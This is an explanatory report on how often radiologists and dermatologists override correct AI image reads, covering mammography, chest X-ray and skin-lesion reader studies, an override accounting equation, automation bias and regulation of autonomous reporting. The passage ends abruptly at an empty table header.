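# When radiologists and dermatologists override correct AI reads

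## How AI reads reach clinicians and how an override is counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now do some of the image reading that radiologists and dermatologists do, such as looking for breast cancer on mammograms, disease on chest X-rays and melanoma in pictures of the skin. Hospitals mostly use it as an aid, where the clinician sees both the image and the software's output and makes the decision. In several studies, the software alone was more accurate than clinicians who could see its output, because they rejected its correct findings more often than they caught its mistakes. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), for instance, reports an experiment in which a chest X-ray system ranked cases more accurately than 78% of 227 radiologists, yet seeing its output did not make the radiologists more accurate on average.

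An *AI read* is an image-analysis system's output for one case. An *assisted clinician* sees the AI read before making the final decision, and overrides it if that decision differs from it. A *wrong override* rejects a correct AI read, while a *right override* replaces a wrong AI read with the correct answer. Clinicians also accept wrong AI reads, and any count that omits these errors will make the software look better than it is.

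### Reading mammograms, chest X-rays and skin lesions

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes invite women who have no symptoms, so nearly all the images are normal (around 97%, according to Vara, a Berlin company that sells mammography software). The reader decides whom to *recall*, or call back for further tests. In Britain's National Health Service, two people read each mammogram (*double reading*). Local rules determine which cases then go to a panel for a decision (*arbitration*, or consensus discussion). *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a study in which one screening service sent a case to arbitration when the two readers disagreed, and another did so when either reader wanted a recall. Xi and Golden work at Google, whose system the study tested.

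Doctors usually order chest X-rays to investigate a patient's complaint. Besides the image, the radiologist may have the patient's history, laboratory results and the doctor's notes, which can change the diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity, a pale patch on the film that could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia the likely cause, while cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. The software in their experiment used only the image, which is one reason a radiologist might reasonably overrule it.

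The clinician examines a skin lesion by eye, and often through a dermatoscope (a lighted magnifier), then decides whether to leave it, watch it or biopsy it. The clinician often has to decide which diagnosis fits, such as melanoma, a harmless mole or a basal cell carcinoma, and not just whether disease is present.

### What the clinician sees, and when

An AI read can tell the clinician much less than the word "read" suggests. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) examined 104 image-reading products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Of these, 59% were triage products, which flag a suspicious case but don't mark the suspicious area on the image. Another 19% were detection products, which mark regions for the clinician to inspect. Diagnostic products give a score, such as 1 to 10, or less often a category,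 such as low, medium or high suspicion. Some products combine a score with marked regions. Among research systems, the one in the chest X-ray experiment showed radiologists a probability for each condition, and a skin system may show a ranked list of diagnoses.

Few of the 104 products offered an explanation beyond a location. Five described a lesion in words, five gave measurements, and one displayed similar past cases. A radiologist who disagrees with a flag that has no explanation therefore has little to check it against, though a marked region shows where to look again.

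AI reads also reach clinicians at different times. A triage flag moves a case up the queue before the clinician opens it. Detection and diagnostic products work while the clinician is reading. Other software checks the diagnosis afterwards, and Grand Challenge, an online register of imaging products, has a separate entry for this use. The arbitration panel in the study that Xi and Golden describe also saw the AI read at this later stage, along with its highlighted regions and the first human reader's opinion.

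If clinicians record an answer before seeing the AI read, researchers can compare it with the final answer and see every change of mind. If the AI read is on screen from the start, researchers have only the final decision. They can still count overrides, but they need a separate unassisted reading of the same cases to know what the clinician would have decided without the AI.

### The measures

Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 10 of them have breast cancer. A reader recalls 40 women, of whom 8 have cancer.

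- *Recall rate* is the share of women called back: 40 of 1,000, or 4%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that the reader catches: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases that the reader clears: 958 of 990, or about 97%.
- *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer: 8 of 40, or 20%.
- An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one: one of the two missed women finds a lump fourteen months later.

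These invented figures are close to real ones. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) reports that PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in Germany, found 6.7 cancers and 37.4 recalls per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.7 cancers and 38.3 recalls with standard double reading. Dividing cancers by recalls gives a PPV of roughly 18% with AI and 15% without.

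Sensitivity and specificity both depend on how suspicious a reader must be before recalling someone. A reader who recalls patients on weaker suspicion catches more cancers but also alarms more healthy women. The *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, doesn't depend on a single cut-off because it measures how well a reader ranks cases across all of them. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for a perfect ranking. The software in the chest X-ray experiment had an AUC of 0.85, which means that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one about 85 times in 100.

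All of these measures need a *reference standard*, which is what a study counts as the correct answer. For a skin lesion, it may be the biopsy result. For mammograms, the Google study followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening round. A reference standard is harder to set for chest X-rays because most chest conditions have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for example, can be seen only on imaging, in surgery or at autopsy. Where tests do exist, doctors order them mainly for patients who already look ill, so the records contain little information about the rest. Agarwal and colleagues instead asked five experienced chest radiologists how probable the condition was in each case, and counted it as present if their average was above 50%.

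The choice of reference standard affects which overrides count as wrong. If the standard is an expert panel, a "wrong" override is one that five experts disagreed with, and they could be mistaken. Using long follow-up as the standard can be harsh on the clinician. If a screening panel decides not to recall a woman and her cancer surfaces thirty months later, that decision counts as a wrong override, even if further tests at the time might have found nothing.

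### Three arms and a hundred cases

To see whether assisted clinicians lose accuracy that the AI could have provided, a study has to compare the clinician alone, the AI alone and the assisted clinician on the same cases and against the same reference standard. Many studies leave out the AI alone. If a clinician gets 80% of cases right alone and 85% with the AI, the assistance has helped patients. But if the AI alone would have got 90% right, the clinician gained only half of the available improvement, and a study that didn't measure the AI alone can't show this. Adding that measurement takes little extra work, because the software has already produced its reads and someone only has to score them.

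Manufacturers, by contrast, tend to report how the AI performs alone but not how clinicians perform with it. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* reviewed authorisations up to June 2024 and found testing with a human in the loop for only 56 (8%) of the 717 radiology devices with submission documents at the FDA. McNamara and colleagues note that the core study the FDA requires for triage products tests the software by itself. Combining an AI-alone figure from one study with an assisted figure from another does not fill this gap, because the patients and the reference standard will usually differ.

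An invented set of 100 yes-or-no cases shows where accuracy is lost. The clinician and the AI first read each case separately, then the clinician sees the AI's read and makes a final decision. When the two agree, the clinician keeps the shared answer. When they disagree, the clinician adopts the AI's answer in 6 of the 15 cases where only the AI was right, and keeps their own in 4 of the 5 cases where only the clinician was right.

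| First readings | Cases | AI alone correct | Clinician alone correct | Assisted clinician correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Only the AI right | 15 | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Only the clinician right | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 80 | 85 |

The same 85 can be reached by starting from the AI. A final decision is correct in one of two ways. Either the AI was right and the clinician let its answer stand, or the AI was wrong and the clinician replaced its answer with the correct one. The first group is the AI's correct reads minus the wrong overrides. The second group is the right overrides. Adding them gives:

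**assisted accuracy = AI accuracy + right overrides − wrong overrides**

with overrides expressed as a share of all cases. In the example the clinician made 4 right overrides and 9 wrong ones, so 90 + 4 − 9 = 85. The equation is bookkeeping and holds whatever the clinician's reasons were, provided each case has one correct answer and the AI read amounts to a definite answer. It also holds for skin lesions with many possible diagnoses. There a clinician can reject one wrong diagnosis in favour of another, which leaves the total unchanged.

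An assisted clinician therefore beats the AI only when right overrides outnumber wrong ones. In a yes-or-no task, this means more than half of the overrides must be right, and this clinician was right in 4 of 13. Making all 5 possible right overrides and no wrong ones would have given a score of 95. The other 5 cases would still be wrong, because both the AI and the clinician first read them incorrectly.

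The clinician in the example showed a little skill in telling good AI reads from bad. They adopted the AI's answer in 7 of the 20 disagreements, 6 times correctly and once wrongly, and finished with 85 correct cases. Picking 7 at random would have averaged 83.5. Their larger problem was following the AI too seldom. It was right in 15 of the 20 disagreements, so accepting its answer every time would have given 90 correct cases with no skill. In the one bad adoption, the clinician made the opposite error and gave up a correct answer.

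Overall accuracy can be misleading in screening, where disease is rare. If 10 of 1,000 mammograms show cancer, someone who calls them all normal is 99% accurate but misses every cancer. Applying the equation to the diseased cases alone gives sensitivity, and applying it to the healthy cases alone gives specificity. Separating them matters because the same habit can improve one and worsen the other. In the Google study, the arbitration panels filtered out many false alarms but also overruled the AI's correct recall in 93 cancer cases.

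Researchers also need a cut-off before they can count overrides of a score. In the first of Google's two companion studies, the researchers set a separate cut-off for each screening service to suit the local population and workflow. With a lower cut-off, the software would recommend more recalls, and clinicians would have more to reject, rightly or wrongly. Comparing override counts between studies is therefore risky, even when the software is the same.

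### How much imaging AI decides alone

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries up to June 2026. Of these, 1,230 (76%) were in radiology, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026). About a quarter of all the entries are scanners and other imaging equipment, so the total overstates the number of AI readers. It also doesn't show how many products act without a clinician, but McNamara and colleagues found autonomous use in only one application among the products they examined.

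US rules keep most of this software in a supporting role. The federal definition of detection software, which ETO AGORA's *Medical image analyzer* reproduces, describes it as "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". The rule on diagnostic software for suspected cancer, in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, likewise describes an aid to characterising lesions. In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt certain detection, diagnosis and triage products from review before sale, citing variable performance and the risk of false results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Britain is stricter about the final decision. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* explains that the law currently prohibits autonomous reporting because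 a human operator must sign the report of an imaging study.

The European Union has gone further for some decisions. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has approval there to report normal chest X-rays. It searches for 75 abnormalities, writes the report itself if it finds none and sends every other image to a radiologist, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. In mammography, Vara received a certificate in October 2025 for software that acts as an independent second reader. On September 2, 2026, Vara announced another certificate, which lets its software report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist must still read every other examination, MedTech Dive reported. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the new mode at once, and its monitoring system returns a site to full human reading if performance drifts outside set limits.

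ChestLink and Vara's newest certificate allow only normal reports to be issued without a radiologist. A suspicious AI read still goes to a clinician, who can reject it.

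## Reader studies in mammography and chest X-ray

Researchers usually study AI-assisted clinicians using old images with known outcomes. In a *multi-reader study*, a group of radiologists reads the same cases with and without the AI, and the AI also reads them on its own. Screening finds cancer in fewer than 1 in 100 women, so a random sample of 300 mammograms might contain two cancers, far too few to measure sensitivity. Researchers therefore *enrich* the set with cancer cases, often until these cases make up half of it.

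Reader studies commonly use one of two designs. In a sequential study, the radiologist answers once before seeing the AI read and again straight after. The second answer also benefits from a second look at the image, which might help even if the AI were useless. In the other design, several weeks pass between the two readings so that the radiologists forget the cases.

### Two early studies

In *Changes in cancer detection and false-positive recall in mammography using artificial intelligence* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020), 14 South Korean radiologists, half of them breast specialists and half generalists, read 320 screening mammograms, first alone and then with AI. Of the mammograms, 160 showed cancer, 64 showed a benign lesion and 96 were normal. Pathology reports confirmed the cancers. In the team's larger collection of images, biopsy or at least a year of follow-up imaging confirmed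 the other cases. The radiologists' average AUC was 0.810 alone and 0.881 with the AI, while the AI alone had an AUC of 0.940. Assistance therefore closed 55% of the gap between the radiologists and the AI. Lunit, the Seoul company that makes the software, funded the study and helped prepare the paper.

The radiologists also decided whether to recall each woman, so the override equation applies. With its cut-off at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the software classified 273 of the 320 cases correctly. The average radiologist classified about 236 correctly alone and 255 with the software, and so made about 18 more wrong overrides than right ones. Cancer cases account for about 6 of that difference and women without cancer for about 12.

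Nearly all of the 12 came from a group of 36 women with benign soft-tissue lesions, such as harmless lumps. The software cleared 30 of these women. The average radiologist cleared 16 alone and 18 with the AI. Many doctors would defend these overrides, because a radiologist who can see a lump may want an ultrasound before calling it harmless, whatever the software's score. The recall still counts as a mistake under the reference standard. The software did worse than the radiologists on benign calcifications (specks of calcium), clearing only 12 of 28 women. The average radiologist cleared nearly 15 alone and 14 with the AI, a drop that could be chance.

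The radiologists caught few of the cancers that the software missed. Of the 160 cancers, the software caught 142, and 122 were each caught by more than half of the radiologists. Those 122 included 5 of the 18 that the software missed, leaving 13 that neither the software nor most of the radiologists caught.

The AUC gap in this study is probably a little too wide. The software's score could take any value between 0 and 1, while the radiologists chose from a seven-point scale, which leaves many cases tied. Kim and colleagues joined the few resulting points on the radiologists' ROC curves with straight lines, which tends to lower the AUC. The recall decisions don't have this problem, and the AI, the assisted radiologist and the unassisted radiologist rank in the same order on them.

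Chest X-rays are a broader task because one image can show many different abnormalities. *Effect of a comprehensive deep learning model* (Seah et al., 2021) measured radiologists' accuracy on 127 findings. The average AUC was 0.713 for radiologists alone, 0.808 for radiologists with the AI and 0.957 for the AI alone. Assistance improved accuracy on 102 findings and reduced it on none, but it closed only 39% of the gap between unassisted radiologists and the AI. The AI alone was more accurate than unassisted radiologists on 117 of the 124 findings it could predict.

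### Later studies with all three arms

Lee and colleagues repeated the mammography comparison in 2022 with 200 cases, half of them cancers, again using Lunit's software. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the screening literature, gives their results for specialists and generalists.

| Study and readers | AUC alone | AUC assisted | AUC of AI alone | Share of gap closed |
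|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, breast specialists | 0.847 | 0.892 | 0.940 | 48% |
| Kim and colleagues, generalists | 0.772 | 0.869 | 0.940 | 58% |
| Seah and colleagues, chest X-ray | 0.713 | 0.808 | 0.957 | 39% |
| Lee and colleagues, breast specialists | 0.813 | 0.884 | 0.915 | 70% |
| Lee and colleagues, generalists | 0.684 | 0.833 | 0.915 | 65% |

The generalists gained more than the specialists in both mammography studies, but they started further behind and still finished below them.

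AI assistance helped much less in Singapore. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.93 for the AI alone, 0.90 for consultants and about 0.85 for residents (radiologists in training). With the AI, junior residents gained 0.008 and senior residents 0.027, and either gain could be due to chance. The juniors closed roughly a tenth of their gap with the AI, but the exact share is unclear because the paper gives two slightly different starting values for the residents. The paper also calls the AI's lead over the consultants significant, although its own test (p = 0.21) doesn't support this.

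*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, a 2025 study, used abdominal rather than chest X-rays to look for intussusception, in which one part of a child's bowel slides into the next. Three radiologists caught 49.7% of the affected children alone and 47.6% with the AI, while the AI alone caught 81.7%. With the AI, the radiologists' specificity rose from 77.1% to 93%, above the AI's own 81.7%, though much of that rise came from one radiologist who had started at 55%. The radiologists seem to have used the AI to withdraw false alarms while largely ignoring its detections. Whether the assisted radiologists or the AI alone did better depends on how one weighs a missed bowel emergency against an unnecessary further test, and most parents would accept the further test.

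Radiologists sometimes outperform the software. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* (2023) compared eight commercial products with 204 radiologists from 11 countries on chest X-rays and mammograms. The radiologists' AUC was 0.96 and the AI's was 0.87. A radiologist who always deferred to the AI in such a setting would do harm.

### When the AI is wrong

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit's software, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and placed false marks on the mammograms of 14 of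 the 20 women without cancer. The reference standard was pathology or three years of follow-up.

On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about ten cancers) without the AI to 39% (five or six) with it. On the 14 healthy women with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, because readers had wanted to recall most of these women without the AI and recalled fewer with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram with three marks, which scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

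Both changes amount to fewer recalls. Every reader did the unassisted round first, so a general drift towards recalling fewer women in the second round would move both figures in the same direction. The fall on the missed cancers was much larger (32 points against 18), so drift alone probably doesn't explain it, but it could explain part of it.

The eye tracking showed small changes. On the missed cancers, readers fixated (rested their gaze on a point) 0.44 times per second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. On the falsely marked cases, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie reports this second result for the missed cancers, but the team's abstract reports it for the false marks. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that correct AI reads did not change how the readers looked at the images. Taib's team concluded that readers searched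 less when the software failed to mark the right place. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane writes that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism". That seems too strong, because the rate of fixations fell by about 6% while sensitivity nearly halved, and a reader can look straight at a cancer and still dismiss it.

Another eye-tracking study found that AI could direct radiologists' attention usefully. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues (2025) had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half with cancer, and did not deliberately overrepresent AI errors in the set. With AI, the radiologists had a higher AUC and spent longer looking at the true lesions. Their reading time did not change measurably, according to a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that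 published the study.

An earlier experiment, which simulated the AI, found an even larger effect than Taib's. Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had suggested a category for each of 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the least experienced readers chose the correct category 19.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%.

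The two experiments show that experienced readers can give up their own correct answers, but neither measures whether AI does more good than harm. Taib's set was designed so that the software was right on only 32 of 60 cases, and the other experiment also had a high error rate, with 12 wrong suggestions in 40. Taib's team also acknowledged that it had tested one company's software on readers who had little practice with AI.

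### Correct prompts that radiologists dismissed

Radiologists had already used an older kind of mammography software, *computer-aided detection* (CAD), for years. It marked suspicious spots using features its designers had specified by hand and produced many false marks. The radiology researcher Robert Nishikawa and his colleagues found that radiologists ignored 71% of its correct detections.

The false marks help to explain this. In *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, an early Diagnostic Imaging report on Nishikawa's work, the software made about two false marks per case, about 600 in total, and the radiologists rightly ignored most of them. Radiologists who get used to dismissing marks will dismiss some correct ones too. Health Imaging's *AJR* summarises a later paper in which less experienced radiologists relied on CAD more and ignored fewer of its correct marks. Nishikawa's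 team estimated that a radiologist who recognised only a third of the correct detections might need to read several thousand screening mammograms before finding the software useful. Cancer is so rare in screening that CAD seldom shows a radiologist one they missed.

Readers took some account of the marks in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008). They failed to recall the woman in 22 of 119 cases (18%) when CAD had marked her cancer in the right place, and in 164 of 193 (85%) when it had not. Some of this difference must come from the cancers themselves, since a tumour faint enough to escape the software is often hard for a person to see. Readers also dismissed the marks for 515 of the 555 healthy women whose films CAD had marked.

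In a later British trial, a single reader using CAD recalled 160 of 201 women with cancer. The software had correctly marked the cancer in 16 of the 41 women the reader did not recall. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* reports that Gilbert's team looked for a pattern in lesion size, subtlety and the number of marks, but found nothing obvious.

CAD could also make readers too relaxed. Patient Care Online's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* describes a study by Stephen Taplin in which doctors were less likely to send a visible lesion for further tests when the software left it unmarked than when they read without the software. A 2011 analysis of 1.6 million American mammograms, summarised by Radiology Today, found that in practice CAD lowered specificity without improving detection.

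### How one group of readers can make both errors

The same clinician can make wrong overrides and show automation bias, because the two errors occur on different cases. In the invented example from the previous section, the AI was right in 15 of the 20 disagreements and the clinician in 5. A clinician who followed the AI in a random half of the disagreements would make 7.5 wrong overrides and accept 2.5 wrong AI reads on average. Both errors would come from being unable to tell which AI reads are right, not from trusting the AI too much or too little overall.

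*Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation* describes a simulation with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms that comes close to testing overrides of correct AI reads. In cases the researchers deliberately made discordant, automation bias occurred in 36.1% and anchoring bias, the tendency to stick to a first impression, in 33.9%.

Readers also seem to respond differently to marked and unmarked images. They have to decide whether to act on each mark, and those used to screening software know that most marks are false. When the software marks nothing, they have no such decision to make. This would explain why readers dismiss correct marks and also miss cancers that the software leaves unmarked.

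When readers see the AI result may also matter. Kim's radiologists had already recorded their decisions when they saw the AI read, and they kept most of their recalls of benign lumps even where the software found nothing. Taib's readers had the marks available while reading, and they missed cancers that the software had not marked. Both studies used Lunit's software, but the readers and cases differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

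Advising radiologists to trust the AI less would lead them to accept fewer wrong reads but override more correct ones. Which error matters more depends on how often the AI is wrong. On Kim's cases, a radiologist who accepted every AI read would have read 18 more of the 320 cases correctly than the average assisted radiologist. On Taib's cases, a radiologist who did the same would have been right only 53% of the time.

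### The same pattern outside medicine

Like radiologists, people doing other tasks often fall short of a stronger AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from reading medical images to spotting fake hotel reviews, and a human made the final decision in more than 95% of the combined systems. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations so that researchers can compare studies with different scales.

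On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When the AI was better than the human, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54, 95% CI −0.71 to −0.37). When the human was better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46).

In one experiment, an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People working alone were 55% accurate on the reviews, and with the AI they reached 69%, which was still below the AI alone. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the figures, though their analysis didn't test it directly.

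Part of the result follows from the set-up, because when the AI is much better than the person who makes the final decision, any imperfect use of its advice will leave the pair less accurate than the AI alone. The pooled studies also varied enormously and included students and paid online workers as well as doctors, so −0.54 does not predict the effect in a particular radiology department. The pooled result still makes it less likely that the mammography and chest X-ray findings are specific to radiologists or to one company's software.

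### From the test set to the clinic

A flag is more likely to be right in a test set enriched with cancers than in ordinary screening. In Kim's set, the software flagged 171 women, of whom 142 (83%) had cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a screening programme where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, it would flag about 5 women with cancer and 180 without, so only 3% of its flags would be right. That figure is too low, because Kim's set was unusually rich in benign lesions that resemble cancer. But even with a specificity of 95%, about nine flags in ten would be false. Nobody told Kim's radiologists how many cancers the set contained, so some of their wrong overrides may have come from a habit of scepticism that makes sense in screening but not in an enriched test.

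Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers are more likely to miss targets when they are rarer. A study enriched with cancer cases could therefore understate how often radiologists miss cancers in real screening, with or without the AI.

Radiologists' decisions in a reader study don't affect patients' care, and this may change how readily they recall women. Kim's radiologists, reading without AI, recalled 28% of the women without cancer. Recall rates in the German PRAIM study were below 4% of all women screened. The many benign lesions in Kim's set explain some of the difference, but a needless recall also has fewer consequences when no woman has to come back.

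Radiologists in these studies often work without earlier mammograms or the patient's history. In a clinic, they might see that a lump has not changed for six years and leave it alone. Withholding that information handicaps radiologists but not software that reads only the current image.

Some evidence suggests that reader studies overstate the AI's performance relative to radiologists. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of sixteen studies. In the reader studies, the AI had a pooled AUC of 0.87 on standard mammograms, compared with 0.81 for radiologists. When researchers compared the AI with decisions that radiologists had made in actual screening, the two performed about equally. But that comparison is biased in the radiologists' favour, because women whom the original radiologist recalled had further tests, whereas a cancer that only the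 AI would have flagged might go undiagnosed and be counted as a false alarm.

The software may also have done better on Kim's test cases than it would elsewhere, because one of the two hospitals that supplied them had also supplied almost 50,000 mammograms for developing the software. The team chose the 0.1 cut-off to reach a sensitivity of 90% on its own data. At that cut-off, specificity was 92% on South Korean images, 80% on American ones and 77% on British ones, although the developers had included images from all three countries in training. A version trained only on South Korean images did worse abroad, with an AUC of 0.87 on the British set.

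Cut-offs can also fail in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a trial installation of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites. The system's scores shifted on the new images, and the researchers had to recalibrate the cut-off. Until the cut-off is recalibrated, a radiologist may well be right to override more of the software's flags than the published studies would recommend.

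## Skin lesion studies with dermatologists and other clinicians

Skin lesion studies often ask clinicians to choose between several diagnoses. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested PanDerm, a model trained on over two million skin images. In it, 41 clinicians sorted dermoscopic images (photographs taken through a dermatoscope) into seven kinds of lesion, with and without PanDerm's probability for each kind. The clinicians were right 69% of the time alone and 80% with PanDerm, which was right 81% of the time by itself.

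The gap between 80% and 81% could easily be chance (P = 0.779). In the override equation, it means wrong overrides outnumbered right ones by about one case in 100. The clinicians may have overridden PanDerm rarely, or often with good and bad overrides cancelling out. Either way, a clinic that took PanDerm's top diagnosis every time would have done as well on these images. The clinicians' input therefore added no measurable accuracy, but there is no good evidence that it reduced accuracy. Yan and colleagues describe assisted clinicians and PanDerm alone as equivalent, which the study wasn't precise enough to show. The 95% confidence interval for the assisted clinicians ran from 76% to 84%, so the data are compatible with a true loss of five points or a gain of three.

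In a second study in the same paper, clinicians assisted by PanDerm still scored well below PanDerm alone. Thirty-seven readers from five countries looked at ordinary photographs covering 128 skin conditions, and independent dermatologists graded each first-choice diagnosis from 1 (badly wrong) to 4 (exactly right). The readers averaged 2.83 alone and 3.08 with PanDerm, and PanDerm alone averaged 3.6. With its help, the readers closed about a third of the gap between their unaided score and PanDerm's, compared with about nine-tenths in the dermoscopy study.

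Yan and colleagues think that clinicians accepted PanDerm's suggestions selectively instead of following them blindly, and they call this a balanced way to use AI. But being selective only helps if clinicians reject the incorrect suggestions, and in the second study the readers evidently rejected many correct ones. The number of conditions may explain part of the difference, though the paper doesn't test this. A clinician can check a suggestion of melanoma against familiar features, but has far fewer to check when the software suggests a rare rash.

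### Two experiments from 2020

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, had already used the same public set of test images with a simpler neural network. Their 302 raters came from 41 countries, and more than half were board-certified dermatologists. Each rater diagnosed batches of 28 images, first alone and then with one form of help. The AI output came in three forms:

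- a probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- a single probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images from a database, with their known diagnoses

Showing raters the seven probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, while showing them a probability of malignancy or similar images produced no improvement. A probability of malignancy doesn't distinguish a melanoma from a basal cell carcinoma. Raters shown similar images had to work out the diagnosis from the resemblance, which took 16.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.6 seconds for the seven probabilities. They also looked at fewer of the images as the test went on.

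The assisted raters scored 77.0%, almost the same as the software's average of 77.7% across the seven kinds of lesion. This average is a fairer comparison than the software's 80.3% on the full test set, because most of that set consists of ordinary moles, whereas each batch shown to raters contained four images of every kind of lesion. Tschandl and colleagues write in their abstract that good AI support improves accuracy over either AI or physicians alone. Their individual raters didn't beat the AI, but a separate analysis that combined many raters' answers with the AI's probabilities reached 81.0%, compared with 76.9% for the AI on the same images.

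Raters with less experience gained more. The least experienced changed their first diagnosis in 26.0% of cases and the most experienced in 14.7%. Experts gained 13.4 points on cases where they had been unsure, and nothing on cases where they had been confident. (The team inferred confidence from how quickly a rater had answered.)

The researchers also altered some of the AI outputs so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis ranked first, and showed them to 155 raters. The median rater gained 9.5 points with the genuine outputs and lost 6.3 points with the altered ones, which misled experts too. Real AI mistakes may be harder to spot than these, because software usually confuses lesions that look alike.

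An AI read can also be right for a reason the clinician has overlooked. When the software identified pigmented actinic keratoses, patches of sun-damaged skin that can become cancerous, it relied heavily on the skin around the lesion. The team taught medical students to look for sun damage there, and the students' accuracy on these lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. A clinician who examines only the lesion might see no reason for the AI's answer and reject it.

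Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, recorded what dermatologists did each time they disagreed with the software. Twelve board-certified dermatologists from German university hospitals each judged 100 images, half melanomas and half harmless moles. They were right 65.0% of the time alone and 73.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 81.9%.

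Only the AI was right on 27% of the images, and the dermatologist kept the wrong answer in 54% of these cases. Only the dermatologist was right on another 10%, and switched to the AI's wrong answer in 39% of these cases. Per 100 images, dermatologists wrongly overrode the AI about 15 times and rightly overrode it about 6 times, which accounts for the gap between the AI's 82 correct answers and their 73 (82 + 6 − 15 = 73). They lost about 4 correct answers per 100 images by accepting wrong AI reads.

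The dermatologists weren't very good at telling which AI reads to accept. They switched to the AI's answer in 46% of the disagreements where it was right and in 39% of those where it was wrong, and with so few readers the difference could be due to chance. If they had switched equally often but at random, they would have gained about 7 points instead of 8.6. They improved mostly because the AI was usually right when it disagreed with them. Maron and colleagues partly credit the dermatologists' ability to judge when to trust the software, but these figures provide little support for that explanation.

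The software displayed its confidence on a scale from 0% to 100%, which could have helped the dermatologists decide when to switch. In disagreements, this confidence averaged 65% when the software was right and 33% when it was wrong. The dermatologists made limited use of it, as the average was 63% when they switched and 54% when they didn't. However, they may have been learning, because after receiving their results halfway through the assisted round, they accepted 52% of the software's correct answers in disagreements, up from 39%.

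The AI's lead in this experiment was probably larger than it would be elsewhere, because the software had trained on other images from the same archive. The dermatologists were coauthors of the paper. They had to name the type of lesion rather than decide whether to remove it, and in a clinic many would have removed a mole they weren't sure about.

### Do specialists know more or listen less?

Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, reviewed 12 studies with 67,700 diagnostic evaluations and pooled the results of ten. Overall, AI raised clinicians' sensitivity from 74.8% to 81.1% and their specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%, though the gains varied with the clinicians' training.

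| Clinicians | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity alone | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
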